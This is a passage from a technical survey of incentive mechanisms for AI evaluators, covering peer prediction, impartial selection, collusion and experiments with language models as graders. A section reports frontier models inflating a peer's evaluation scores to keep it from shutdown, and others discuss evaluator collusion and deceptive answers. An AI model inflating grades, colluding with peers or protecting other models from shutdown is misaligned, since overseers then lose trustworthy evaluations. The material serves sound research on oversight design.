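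Reporting "pass" on every item no longer avoids a fail, because the designer inserts one at random. The inserted fail usually falls on an item where the evaluator saw a pass, which lowers the expected total to 7.67. The evaluator can influence only which items are marked "fail", and a fail is most likely to match on an item where the evaluator saw a fail.

The same reasoning shows that the mechanism is SD-truthful for any fixed numbers, as long as the signals are self-predicting. Given what the evaluator saw, its total score is a sum of independent coin tosses, one per item. Lying can only replace some tosses with less favourable ones, so it can't raise the chance of reaching any given threshold. The designer doesn't have to know how common fails are.

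However, honest reporting often does no better than misreporting. Suppose the designer requires 50 fails out of 100 and the evaluator sees only ten. The designer will change 40 randomly chosen passes to fails, so the evaluator loses nothing by changing 40 at random itself and reporting 50 fails. If it can tell doubtful passes from clear ones, it does better by changing the doubtful ones. This is less of a problem when the required numbers are close to the true shares, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

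With three grades, the designer also has to decide which grade should replace a surplus one, and the evaluator has more ways to manipulate the result. Suppose an evaluator sees one low and one medium item, and the designer wants one medium and one high. Changing the low to a high alters the fewest grades. Suppose also that a peer never says "high" when the evaluator saw a low, and says "medium" 60% of the time when the evaluator saw a medium. An honest evaluator then expects 0.6 matches but can never get two.

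If it instead reports the low item as medium and the medium item as high, with match probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, it expects only 0.5 matches but matches both 6% of the time. An evaluator paid only for a perfect score prefers this lie. Zhang and colleagues state that with three grades, enforced agreement is SD-truthful for all fixed numbers only if the designer changes as few grades as possible and each peer grade is equally likely after every signal that doesn't match it. On an ordered scale, a peer's "high" would have to be as likely after the evaluator saw a low as after it saw a medium, which is implausible. The designer can still choose the changes so that honesty has the highest average score if it knows all the match probabilities.

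### How much the score responds to effort

A flat reward is SD-truthful but gives evaluators no incentive to put in effort, so designers also need to know how well a score tracks effort. Suppose an evaluator reads a share e of the items and guesses the rest at random, choosing each grade as often as it normally occurs. A mechanism's sensitivity is the rate at which the expected score rises with e, divided by the score's standard deviation.

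Zhang and colleagues compare mechanisms using data from 18 people who judged whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. The table shows the results of applying their model to that dataset's error rates, with 100 items and an evaluator that reads them all.

| Mechanism | SD-truthful here? | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Yes | 4.2 |
| Peer truth serum | No | 4.1 |
| Correlated agreement, items reused | No | 4.0 |
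| Enforced agreement, true shares | Yes | 3.8 |
| Enforced agreement, half and half | Yes | 2.9 |
| Peer truth serum, lottery per item | Yes | 2.8 |
| Correlated agreement, each item used once | Yes | 2.0 |
| Correlated agreement, each item used once, with lotteries | Yes | 1.3 |
| Output agreement, one lottery for the batch | Yes | 0.4 |

A sensitivity of 3.8 means that reading everything instead of nothing raises the expected score by 3.8 standard deviations. With a single lottery, the difference is less than half a standard deviation and would be hard to see in one batch. Splitting a batch into K groups makes the score √K times as sensitive as it would be with a single lottery.

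Output agreement ranks first because the signals in this dataset are self-dominating. When one judge gives the rarer label, a second judge also gives it 61% of the time. A designer who could rely on this wouldn't need the other mechanisms to get SD-truthfulness. The other mechanisms matter when peers miss a rare fault at least as often as they see it. In the example with 10% fails, output agreement gives no strict incentive to report them, and enforced agreement has a sensitivity of 2.5, about twice the 1.3 of the peer truth serum with lotteries.

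With more than two grades, the peer truth serum with lotteries is the most sensitive option that doesn't require self-dominance. On a second dataset, in which 110 people sorted tweets into four sentiment classes, its sensitivity is 5.6 for 100 items, compared with 2.6 for correlated agreement with lotteries.

### Asking for a ranking instead

Enforced agreement in effect makes evaluators grade on a curve, so a designer could just ask which items are best. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluators that rank items, sort them into tiers of fixed sizes or name the best K. An evaluator gains a point for each pair of items that it and its peer put in the same order, and loses a point for each pair they put in opposite orders. If the evaluator ranks three answers A, B, C and its peer ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree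 on one, so the score is 1. When evaluators name only the best K, this score is a rescaled version of enforced agreement.

The mechanism is SD-truthful even if evaluators see much more than they report, such as a detailed quality score for each item. The main condition is that, for any two items, every evaluator is more likely to see them in their true order than in reverse, whatever it sees of the other items. Evaluators may differ in accuracy, but before reading the items they must have no reason to expect one to be better than another.

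The proof turns a false ranking into the honest one by repeatedly swapping adjacent items that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one comparison, and a peer is more likely to agree with the corrected order than with the false one. Chen and colleagues show that each swap therefore leaves the evaluator at least as likely to reach any given score threshold.

If evaluators rank different subsets of the items, the designer should score each evaluator against a single randomly chosen peer. If the designer instead adds up scores against several peers, an honest report can be more likely than a dishonest one to get the lowest possible total, for instance when some peers are accurate and others are nearly random.

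In simulations with 25 evaluators, the ranking score became the most sensitive of the mechanisms tested as the number of items grew, ahead of enforced agreement and, where numerical signals were available, the determinant mechanism. The simulated evaluators were designed to satisfy the condition. In a real dataset of people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, their rankings usually scored better than random ones, but not at every threshold.

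As with the determinant mechanism, the designer can shuffle and relabel the items separately for each evaluator to prevent coordination on a fixed order. If evaluators can then use only their signals of quality, no joint strategy earns more than honesty, and the only other strategy that earns as much is for every evaluator to reverse its ranking. Copies of a model could still coordinate by ranking items by length. The theorem also doesn't cover an evaluator that spots a flaw its peers usually miss, because that evaluator expects its peers to rank the flawed item too high.

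### Utilities that depend on more than one's own score

SD-truthfulness covers any increasing function of an evaluator's own score, but a tournament prize depends on rank, and therefore also on the scores of others. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining SD-truthful mechanisms with tournaments. In their simulation of 50 evaluators grading 50 items each, the enforced agreement mechanism with tournament prizes could elicit a given level of effort for a smaller total payment than any of the mechanisms with payments linear in the score. The simulation varied how hard evaluators worked but not whether they lied.

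An evaluator can gain by lying in a tournament even if the scores are SD-truthful. Suppose half of all items are good, and evaluators A, B and C judge them correctly 80%, 90% and 70% of the time, with independent errors. The designer uses output agreement, scoring A on its agreement with C and B on its agreement with A. If everyone is honest, A matches C on 62% of items and B matches A on 74%, so A usually ranks below B. If A inverts all its grades, its own score falls to 38%, but B's falls to 26%. Over 100 items, A then almost always ranks above B.

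Scoring both A and B against C stops A from affecting B's score, but their scores are still correlated. Suppose there is one item and a prize only for an outright win. A then wins only if it matches C and B doesn't. Since B is more accurate than C, C is usually wrong when the two disagree, so A has an 11% chance of winning if it is honest and 23% if it lies.

The result also does not cover an evaluator whose utility depends on the decision about the item, because two strategies with the same distribution of scores can lead to different decisions.

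## Evaluators with a stake in one another's grades

Suppose ten models answer the same question, and each approves any of the others' answers that it rates as good. The designer deploys the model with the most approvals, so every evaluator is also a candidate. If A and B lead with five approvals each and one of B's comes from A, then A can win outright by withdrawing that approval, even if it rates B's answer as good.

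### Impartial selection

A selection rule is impartial if an agent's report never affects its own chance of winning. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, study rules under which each agent nominates one other. If xᵢ is agent i's nomination and φ gives the winner, impartiality requires that

φ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = i if and only if φ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) = i

for every other nomination xᵢ′ that i could make. They assume that an agent's selfish interest is only in whether it wins, and that it also has a disinterested opinion about who else should.

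One impartial rule names a default winner and ignores the default's own vote. Any other candidate needs a strict majority of the remaining votes to win. A candidate can break a rival's majority by changing its vote, but the default then wins, so the candidate gains nothing. However, the default can win without a single nomination. Holzman and Moulin prove that every deterministic impartial rule must sometimes choose a candidate that nobody nominated or reject one that everyone else nominated. The designer also can't count the votes anonymously, because if all ballots are interchangeable and none can affect its author's chances, the same candidate always wins.

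*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) lets agents approve any number of others, including none, and examines how many approvals an impartial rule can guarantee its winners. A rule without randomness can't guarantee any. Suppose A and B approve only each other and the rule picks A. If B withdraws its approval of A, B must still lose, because an agent's own approvals can't affect whether it wins. A then wins with no approvals, although B has one.

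Picking more winners doesn't help unless everyone wins. Suppose the rule picks two of three models, and C is the one that loses when nobody approves anyone. If C approves nobody, and A and B each approve either C or nobody, there are four cases. C must win in the three cases where it has an approval, because nobody else has any. A's vote can't affect whether A wins, so for each choice B makes, A wins in both cases or neither. A therefore wins an even number of times, and by the same argument so does B. This makes the total number of wins odd, which is impossible because two winners in each of four cases makes eight.

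Alon and colleagues get around this with a random partition. For one winner, the rule has four steps.

1. The designer tosses a coin for each model to put it in one of two groups.
2. Another coin toss decides which group supplies the winner.
3. The designer counts only the approvals that these candidates receive from the other group.
4. The candidate with the most such approvals wins.

The designer randomly makes each model either a candidate, whose vote doesn't count, or a juror, which can't win. The candidate with the most approvals from jurors wins. On average, the winner has at least a quarter as many approvals as the most popular model. Suppose the most popular model has eight. It is a candidate half the time, and when it is, an average of four of its eight supporters are jurors. The winner then has at least as many juror approvals as it does, so the winner's overall average is at least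 0.5 × 4 = 2. With several winners, the designer takes some from each group, and the guarantee approaches the maximum as the number of winners grows. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) extends the one-quarter guarantee to designers who may choose only certain combinations, such as at most one model per developer.

No impartial rule for choosing a single winner can guarantee that the winner's expected number of approvals is more than half the highest number any model received. If two models approve each other and there are no other approvals, one of them wins with a probability of at most 1/2. Under an impartial rule, a model's own approvals can't affect its chance of winning, so that model's chance stays the same if it withdraws its approval, even though it is then the only approved model. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) gives a randomized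 rule that achieves this limit.

### Using what the candidates know

These guarantees are stated in terms of approvals. In *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information*, Niemeyer and Preusser (2025) instead ask which dominant-strategy rule is best for a designer who wants the most valuable candidate, when each agent has private information that may be correlated with everyone's value. Dividing the agents beforehand into jurors and candidates is optimal only with two agents if the designer may choose nobody, or with at most three if it must choose someone. In larger groups, the designer can do better by also using what the candidates know.

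A rule that selects a model after one set of reports must also select it after every other set that differs only in that model's own report. In those cases, the designer can't use the model's information to choose a different one. Lotteries reduce this problem, because a model that wins with probability 0.3 whatever it reports can still influence how the other 0.7 is divided. But finding even the best deterministic rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves large cases efficiently.

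Niemeyer and Preusser therefore propose a simpler rule. Suppose 50 models each have information about three others, and the designer ranks every model by what its peers' reports imply about it. The designer draws one of the top ten at random and checks whether it would have stayed in the top ten whatever it had reported. The model wins if it passes this check, and otherwise nobody wins. A model's own report can move at most three others past it, so at least the top seven pass, and there is no winner at most 30% of the time. Drawing from the top 20 would cut this to 15% but allow weaker models to win. The rule is close to optimal when no agent has crucial information about a large share of the others. A panel of three models doesn't meet this condition, because each report is half of the evidence about each rival.

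### Every report is dominant

An impartial rule removes an agent's motive to lie but gives it no motive to be honest. An agent that cares only about its own selection is indifferent among all its reports, so honesty is dominant only in the sense that, in Holzman and Moulin's words, "every strategy of every player is dominant". Every combination of reports is therefore a Nash equilibrium, including one in which all the models approve the worst answer.

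No rule can fully implement the right choice for such agents when they all know who deserves to win, because their preferences, like those of evaluators that want only reward, are the same whoever that is. An impartial rule must also be bossy if it is to respond to anyone's report, meaning that an agent can change the outcome for others without changing its own. Holzman and Moulin consider bossiness desirable here.

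An evaluator that is indifferent between lying and telling the truth needs only a small incentive to be truthful. A partially honest evaluator tells the truth under an impartial rule because it never gains from lying. So does one that receives a small reward for accuracy on items with a trusted grade, provided the reward outweighs the effort of reading the items. But an equally small incentive to lie is enough to make an indifferent evaluator lie.

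A designer can also give evaluators a reason to report honestly by no longer requiring that honesty be a dominant strategy. In *Selecting a Winner with External Referees* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2023), candidates report whether they are suitable, and outside referees report on them less accurately. If two candidates both have good referee reports, the designer favours one that calls itself suitable. If both have bad ones, the designer favours one that admits to being unsuitable. Claiming to be suitable therefore helps a candidate if its referee report turns out to be good and hurts it if the report turns out to be bad. Suitable candidates are more likely to get good reports, so honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium. When two candidates report on each other instead of themselves, the designer gains nothing over the best dominant-strategy rule. With more than two, the designer gains something,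 but less than it would from self-reports of the same accuracy.

### Friends and enemies

Truthful reporting is no longer even weakly dominant once an agent cares which of its peers wins. Under the partition rule, a juror with a friend among the candidates does best by approving only that friend.

Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, model agents who all know which of them deserve to win. Each pair of agents are friends, enemies or neutral. An agent cares first about its own chance of winning, then about helping its friends and hurting its enemies. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy only if an agent can't use its report to improve its own chance, help its friends or hurt its enemies.

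If the designer knows who is neutral towards whom, it can count only neutral votes. A candidate is eligible if every agent neutral towards it calls it deserving, and the designer draws a winner from the eligible candidates. When calculating a candidate's chance of winning, the designer decides whether each rival is eligible using only the votes of agents neutral towards both. This rule always selects a deserving agent, if there is one, as long as every pair of agents has a third agent neutral towards both.

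Suppose three developers each enter two models, and models favour only those from their own developer. The rule works because any two models have a neutral judge from a developer that made neither of them. With two developers the rule fails, and Bloch and colleagues prove that no other dominant-strategy rule would always select a deserving model either. The rule also assumes that evaluators make no mistakes, since one wrong vote can exclude a deserving model. And because neutral judges have no stake in the outcome, every report is again a dominant strategy for them.

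If the designer doesn't know the relationships, no dominant-strategy rule for four or more agents always selects a deserving agent. For example, agents A, B, C and D could be in either of two situations. In the first, only A deserves to win, and A and B are enemies. In the second, only D deserves to win, and C and D are enemies. All other pairs are neutral in both situations.

If all four report the first situation, A must win. If A switches to reporting the second, A still wins, because its own report can't affect its chance of winning. If B switches too, A must still win, or B would have a reason to lie in the first situation. If all four instead start by reporting the second situation, D must win, and by the same reasoning D still wins after D and then C switch to the first. Both sequences end with A and B reporting the second situation and C and D reporting the first, so the rule would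 have to give the prize to both A and D, which it can't do.

One second-best rule draws two candidates at random and lets the other agents vote between them. If each agent has a 50% chance of being deserving, this rule selects a deserving one at most 75% of the time. Another rule draws an agent at random and lets it choose one of its friends. Under the same assumption, this selects a deserving agent 87.5% of the time if everyone has three friends, but only 50% of the time if everyone has one, which is no better than a random draw.

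A stake in who wins can also give an agent a reason to vote honestly. Alon and colleagues consider agents that gain something whenever a peer they sincerely approve of wins. If these agents value such a peer's win at least as much as their own, the designer can simply select the agents with the most approvals.

### Competing for rank

An evaluator that wants to outrank its peers has an incentive to lower all of their grades. *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2018) studies students who mark one another's exams and whose utility falls as their classmates' scores rise. In the paper's survey of 549 students at an Indian technical institute, 49% expected classmates to mark aggressively to improve their own rank.

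In one mechanism, staff grade a few of the papers, called probes, and each student marks at least two of these without knowing which they are. The designer compares the student's marks with the staff's to estimate the student's bias (how far they mark too high or too low on average) and reliability (how little their marks scatter around that average). The designer then subtracts the bias from the student's other marks and gives more weight to reliable markers. If a student gives 67 and 77 to probes worth 70 and 80, the designer adds 3 to all the student's other marks, so the student gains nothing by marking everyone down.

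Students also earn a score for their marking, and this score resembles a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment. Together, these rules make a student's utility rise with their reliability as a marker, however competitive they are and whatever the other markers do. If reliability takes effort, a modified version gets students to make the socially optimal effort, but only in a Nash equilibrium.

In a classroom test, 40 of 41 final scores were right, and the mechanism was more accurate than taking the median mark. The guarantee assumes that each student has the same bias on every paper, which was true in the test. A model that recognises a rival's style could break this assumption by marking down only that rival.

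Duzhin (2023), in *Learning in Teams*, needs no staff grades but assumes that all the evaluators know the truth. At least five teammates report how much each of them contributed to a project. For each pair, the designer takes the median of what the other teammates say about their relative contributions, and combines these medians into a perceived contribution s for each student, with an average of 1. The student's grade is then

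0.95 × s + 0.05 × (1 − E),

where E is the average relative error of the student's own report, measured against the perceived contributions. (If E exceeds 1, the second term is zero.) If everyone else is honest, a lone liar can't change anybody's s. Suppose all five contributed equally. An honest student gets a grade of 1, and one whose report is off by 20% on average gets 0.99. Honesty is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, even for students who care about rank, because a lone liar can't lower a teammate's grade.

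But the formula uses only the evaluators' reports, so any false account that all five agree on is also an equilibrium. An evaluator that deviates alone can't change the agreed account and loses part of its accuracy bonus.

### Juries made up of the contestants

Pablo Amorós gets rid of bad equilibria by assuming that jurors care who wins. In *Picking the Winners* (2009), all the jurors know which contestants deserve to win, but each may be biased for or against some of them. A juror is fair about two contestants if, other things being equal, it prefers the deserving one to the other. Amorós proves that the designer must know at least one fair juror for every pair of contestants, whatever equilibrium concept the designer uses. Otherwise the jurors' preferences could be the same whichever of the two deserved to win, and no mechanism could respond to the difference.

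With at least three jurors, this condition is also sufficient for full implementation in Nash equilibrium. A jury of three or more contestants meets it if each is biased only towards itself, because for any two contestants there is a third who favours neither. Each juror names a winner and a whole number, and three rules determine the result.

- If all the messages are the same, the contestant they name wins.
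- If only one juror dissents, its choice replaces the agreed winner only if the designer knows it to be fair about those two contestants.
- In all other cases, a formula based on the sum of the numbers picks one juror, whose choice wins.

Suppose A deserves to win against B and C. If all three name A, B can't make itself win, because the designer knows it is biased. B could make C win, but it prefers A. If all three name B, C can make A win instead and gains by doing so. Under the third rule, any juror can choose its number so that the formula picks that juror, and whenever the wrong contestant is winning, some juror would rather have A win.

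Honest reporting is not a dominant strategy here because no member of a jury of contestants is fair about everyone. Implementation in dominant strategies would require the designer to identify such a juror, who could then decide alone.

Amorós acknowledges that the number game is rather artificial. *A natural mechanism to choose the deserving winner* (2010) replaces it with a simpler mechanism for juries of contestants, which works in subgame perfect equilibrium. This equilibrium applies when players move in turn, and requires their strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. But Amorós reports in *Eliciting the deserving winner in the presence of enemies* (2025) that earlier sequential mechanisms fail when jurors also have enemies.

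### When a model protects a peer

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which frontier models inflated a peer model's evaluation scores to keep it from being shut down, without being told to protect it. Let v be the value to an evaluator of such a peer's survival, in points of reward.

Impartial selection can't tolerate any positive v. Its evaluators are otherwise indifferent, so the slightest preference for a peer decides their votes.

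Under the determinant mechanism, honesty stops being dominant for the same reason. If the other grader's reports are uninformative, every strategy earns zero, so an evaluator that wants to protect the model it is grading loses nothing by passing all of that model's answers. But honesty can remain an equilibrium. In the running example, an evaluator with an honest co-grader loses 0.09 points per batch of four items by passing everything, before any scaling up, so doing this isn't worthwhile if v is smaller than that. Peer scoring by stated types also works if the designer has an upper bound on v and scales the rewards to match.

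Spot checks keep honesty dominant as long as v stays below a limit that the designer can calculate. If the designer checks 10% of grades and deducts 5 points from the evaluator for each inflated grade found, inflating a grade benefits the evaluator only if v exceeds 0.5. More frequent checks of the grades that decide a model's survival would raise this limit.

The mean with Groves payments remains secure, but it elicits the grade an evaluator prefers, so it does not prevent evaluators from inflating grades in which they have a stake.

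Amorós's juries have fewer fair jurors when evaluators protect one another. Suppose A and B are copies that protect each other, and C is the only other contestant. Nobody can then judge fairly between A and C, because B favours A. An independent contestant D could do so, but if D is a copy of C that protects it, there is again no fair juror for A and C. As in the friends-and-enemies model, two rival families aren't enough. Members of a third family can judge between the other two if they care about the right result and the designer knows which family each model belongs to.

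### Agreements made in advance

Collusion is easy under an impartial rule. Suppose none of ten models gave a good answer, so honest evaluators approve nobody and the designer breaks the tie at random. Each model wins 10% of the time. Now suppose two of the models, A and B, agree to approve each other. Under the partition rule, they land in different groups half the time, and whichever one is the candidate wins. Each now wins more than 25% of the time. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement, because a model's vote doesn't affect its own chance of winning, so the agreement is a Nash equilibrium.

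Alon and colleagues call a rule group strategyproof if no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. They prove that such a rule can hardly improve on a random draw, even if only pairs can collude. When nobody approves anyone, at least two of the ten models have a 1/9 chance or less of being selected. If these two approve each other, at least one of them must still have a chance of 1/9 or less, or both would have gained. If that model then withdraws its approval of the other, its chance stays the same, and it is the only approved model. The rule therefore can't guarantee more than 1/9 of the maximum number of approvals, compared with 1/10 for a random draw.

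Spot checks make such deals harder to sustain. Suppose an inflated grade gives the model that receives it 0.5 points and the evaluator an expected penalty of 0.1 points. Two models that inflate each other's grades gain 0.4 points each, but either would gain 0.5 by secretly grading honestly. The deal lasts only if they can enforce it or trust each other, as copies of one model perhaps could. If the expected penalty were above 0.5, both would lose points even if they kept the deal.

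Amorós's mechanism also gives colluders a reason to defect. If A deserves to win but B and C agree to send the same message naming B, A's dissent doesn't count and B wins. But C would prefer A to win and could make that happen by copying A's message instead, so B has to offer C something in return.

In Duzhin's mechanism, three colluders on a team of five can raise their own grades at the expense of the other two. Suppose all five teammates contributed equally, but three of them report that they each did twice as much as either of the others. They control the median for every comparison between a colluder and an honest teammate, so their grades rise from 1 to about 1.24 and the honest teammates' grades fall to about 0.63. The accuracy bonus then works against honesty, because an honest teammate would get about 0.64 by repeating the lie. Copies of one model could produce the same result without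 any agreement if they shared the same mistaken view of who did the work.

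## Experiments with language models as evaluators

Experiments on peer scoring with language models test two claims. The first is that honest and accurate answers score higher than deceptive or careless ones. The second is that models become honest when they are trained on the scores. The first claim can hold without the second, because a scoring method that ranks today's answers well may still have a dishonest equilibrium that training could lead models to. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim, and most of it comes from models released in 2024 and early 2025, which are much weaker than current ones.

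### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

In the method of Qiu and colleagues, several participants answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. The expert can be much weaker than the participants. To score participant A against participant B, the designer asks the expert for the probability of B's answer twice, once before it sees A's answer and once after. A's score is

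log Pr(B's answer | A's answer) − log Pr(B's answer).

Suppose the expert first gives B's answer a probability of 0.2. If A's answer raises this to 0.5, A earns ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If A's answer misleads the expert and the probability falls to 0.1, A loses 0.69. The scoring does not require the expert to judge which answer is right. Answers in the experiments typically ran to 300–1,000 words, including the reasoning, so the expert was predicting a whole argument and not just its conclusion.

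On average, this score equals the Shannon mutual information between the two answers, which garbling the answers can't raise. Qiu and colleagues use this to prove that if all participants and experts share prior beliefs about everyone's answers, honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. Honesty isn't a dominant strategy, and the result is only partial implementation, since an equilibrium in which everyone relabels their answers one for one can give the same expected payoff as honesty.

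Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior, so a second theorem covers participants and experts whose priors are independent draws from one population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by lying, provided there are enough participants and experts. Suppose a question has four options and everyone always gives each option a probability of at least 1%, even after seeing someone else's answer. With ε = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts. Even this ε is more than a third of the most that an honest answer can earn on average, which is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The bound is for the worst case, and smaller groups may do just as well. But most of the experiments used a handful of participants and a single expert, so they test the method more than the theorem.

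### How well the scores detect deception

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains and had Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answer them, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the expert. Larger models tended to score higher. Average scores and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.50 across domains, but the correlation ranged from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

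Tests of deception compared copies of the same model that differed only in their prompts. Some copies were instructed to answer well, and others to give false but convincing answers. The expert models had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. Peer scores separated honest from deceptive answers better when the participants were much larger than the expert, and they still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger. An ordinary judge, which marked each answer from 1 to 10, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size.

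Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert relies on the answer it reads. A strong expert can often work out B's answer without A's help, whereas a weak expert depends on A's answer and predicts worse when that answer is misleading. They found the same trend when the participants came from three model families and half of the participants were deceptive, and also with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

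Size explains only part of this, though. The table shows how often the honest answer outscored the deceptive one with just two participants.

| Expert | Participants with 7 billion parameters | Participants with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 80.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 44.3% | 62.4% |
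| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74.1% | 80.6% |

All the participants here are Qwen2.5 models. The 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than chance on participants more than twice its size, and the largest expert was best for the small participants. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers, so the designer still needs a small answer key.

The theorem also doesn't explain why these two-participant tests work. By Bayes' rule, if A's answer makes B's answer 2.5 times as likely, then B's answer makes A's 2.5 times as likely too. An expert with consistent probabilities would therefore find the honest and deceptive answers equally helpful for predicting each other. The gap in their scores must come from something outside the theory, probably the inconsistent probabilities that language models produce. This inconsistency may be reliable enough in practice, but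 a model trained to raise its score could learn to exploit it.

The results also depended on how many participants were deceptive. With four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceivers scored higher than honest participants once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. In this second test, Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with what it would have scored if it alone had switched between honesty and deception, which matters more for incentives than the ranking does. Honesty did better overall in this comparison, even with three deceivers.

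Peer scores were better at detecting lies than honest errors. The next table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer score | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations tend to be low when one variable is a yes-or-no label, but that can't explain the negative ones. With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones. A designer with a model at least as capable as the participants would do better to have that model grade the answers directly.

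### Asking whether two responses share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace the probability estimates with a simpler question. They ask a language model, called the critic, whether two responses come from the same source, such as the same news article. The score is the share of same-source pairs the critic accepts, plus the share of different-source pairs it rejects, minus 1. A critic that accepts 80% of same-source pairs and rejects 90% of different-source pairs gives a score of 0.7, and a critic that guesses gives 0.

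This score is a lower bound on the total variation mutual information, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the joint distribution of the responses and the distribution expected if they were independent. In the pass/fail example where evaluators agree on 80% of items, the probability of each of the four pairs of grades differs by 0.15 from the 0.25 expected under independence, so the measure is 0.3. As with DMI, garbling can't raise this measure, so honesty is a dominant strategy among strategies that only process an agent's own signal. In practice, the designer can only estimate the measure. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026), which studies a family of such measures, finds that their protection against manipulation is approximate and depends on the size of the estimation error.

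Robertson and Koyejo chose total variation because Shannon information is hard to certify from a sample. They prove that if the designer has N pairs of responses and knows only which responses recur and how often, no method that works for every possible distribution can reliably certify more than about ln(2kN²) nats of Shannon information, where a larger k makes exceptions rarer. With 1,000 pairs and k = 20, the limit is 25 bits, however much information the responses share, and raising it by one bit takes about 41% more pairs. For total variation, which can't exceed 1, the corresponding limit is almost exactly 1. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that a particular critic comes close to it.

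The experiments covered translation, summarisation and peer review, with ten datasets and about 30 prompts for each. Some prompts asked for faithful responses, and others asked for distorted or lazy ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses and acted as both the critic and an ordinary judge, so the comparison between the two roles depended mainly on the question the model had to answer. The critic's scores clearly separated good-faith from problematic prompts on all ten datasets, while the judge's scores did so on only four without the source text and on nine with it.

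Single items were harder to judge. On nine datasets, a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair with one problematic response 70–77% of the time, but for peer reviews this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Robertson and Koyejo then altered surface features of summaries of Reddit posts to test whether the scores were robust.

| Change to the summaries | Total variation score | Judge with source text |
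|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.655 |
| Changing the case of every fifth character | 0.707 | 0.598 |
| Adding format tags | 0.745 | 0.667 |
| Adding a fixed string of padding | 0.759 | 0.649 |
| Inserting short codes at intervals | 0.714 | 0.536 |

Without the source text, the judge stayed close to 0.5, which is chance, under every attack. The critic did better. But all four changes also raised the total variation scores slightly, by 0.03 to 0.11, because they gave the responses something extra in common. None of the attacks involved an agent that tries to match its peers, for instance by including as many details from the source as it can. Robertson and Koyejo say this could raise the score while making the response worse.

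The score can also be high when the content is false. On news articles, faithful summaries scored 0.702, human reference summaries 0.636, and summaries with an invented conspiracy theory 0.623. The conspiracy summaries still name the people and events in the article, so the critic can match them to it. Robertson and Koyejo therefore say the score measures information shared with peers, not correctness. The ordinary judge did even worse, rating the conspiracy summaries much higher than the human ones.

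In these experiments the agents followed written instructions and never responded to their scores, so the study is evidence about what the scores detect, but not about whether they would make a model honest.

### When peers make the same mistake

If evaluators tend to make the same errors, peer scores reward those errors. Current models often do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal benchmark question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

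Some overlap is inevitable, because two accurate models will usually both be right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the formula

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two pass/fail graders that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would be expected to agree on 68% of items. If they instead agree on 92%, their similarity is (0.92 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.75. The full measure also uses the models' stated probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

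Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in other data. This trend makes peer scoring less reliable for judging models that people can no longer check, which is where it is most useful.

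Language models also favour similar models when they act as judges. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The effect also held between model families, so a designer can't avoid it just by stopping models from judging others in the same family. These results are correlations, however, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge without also changing its ability.

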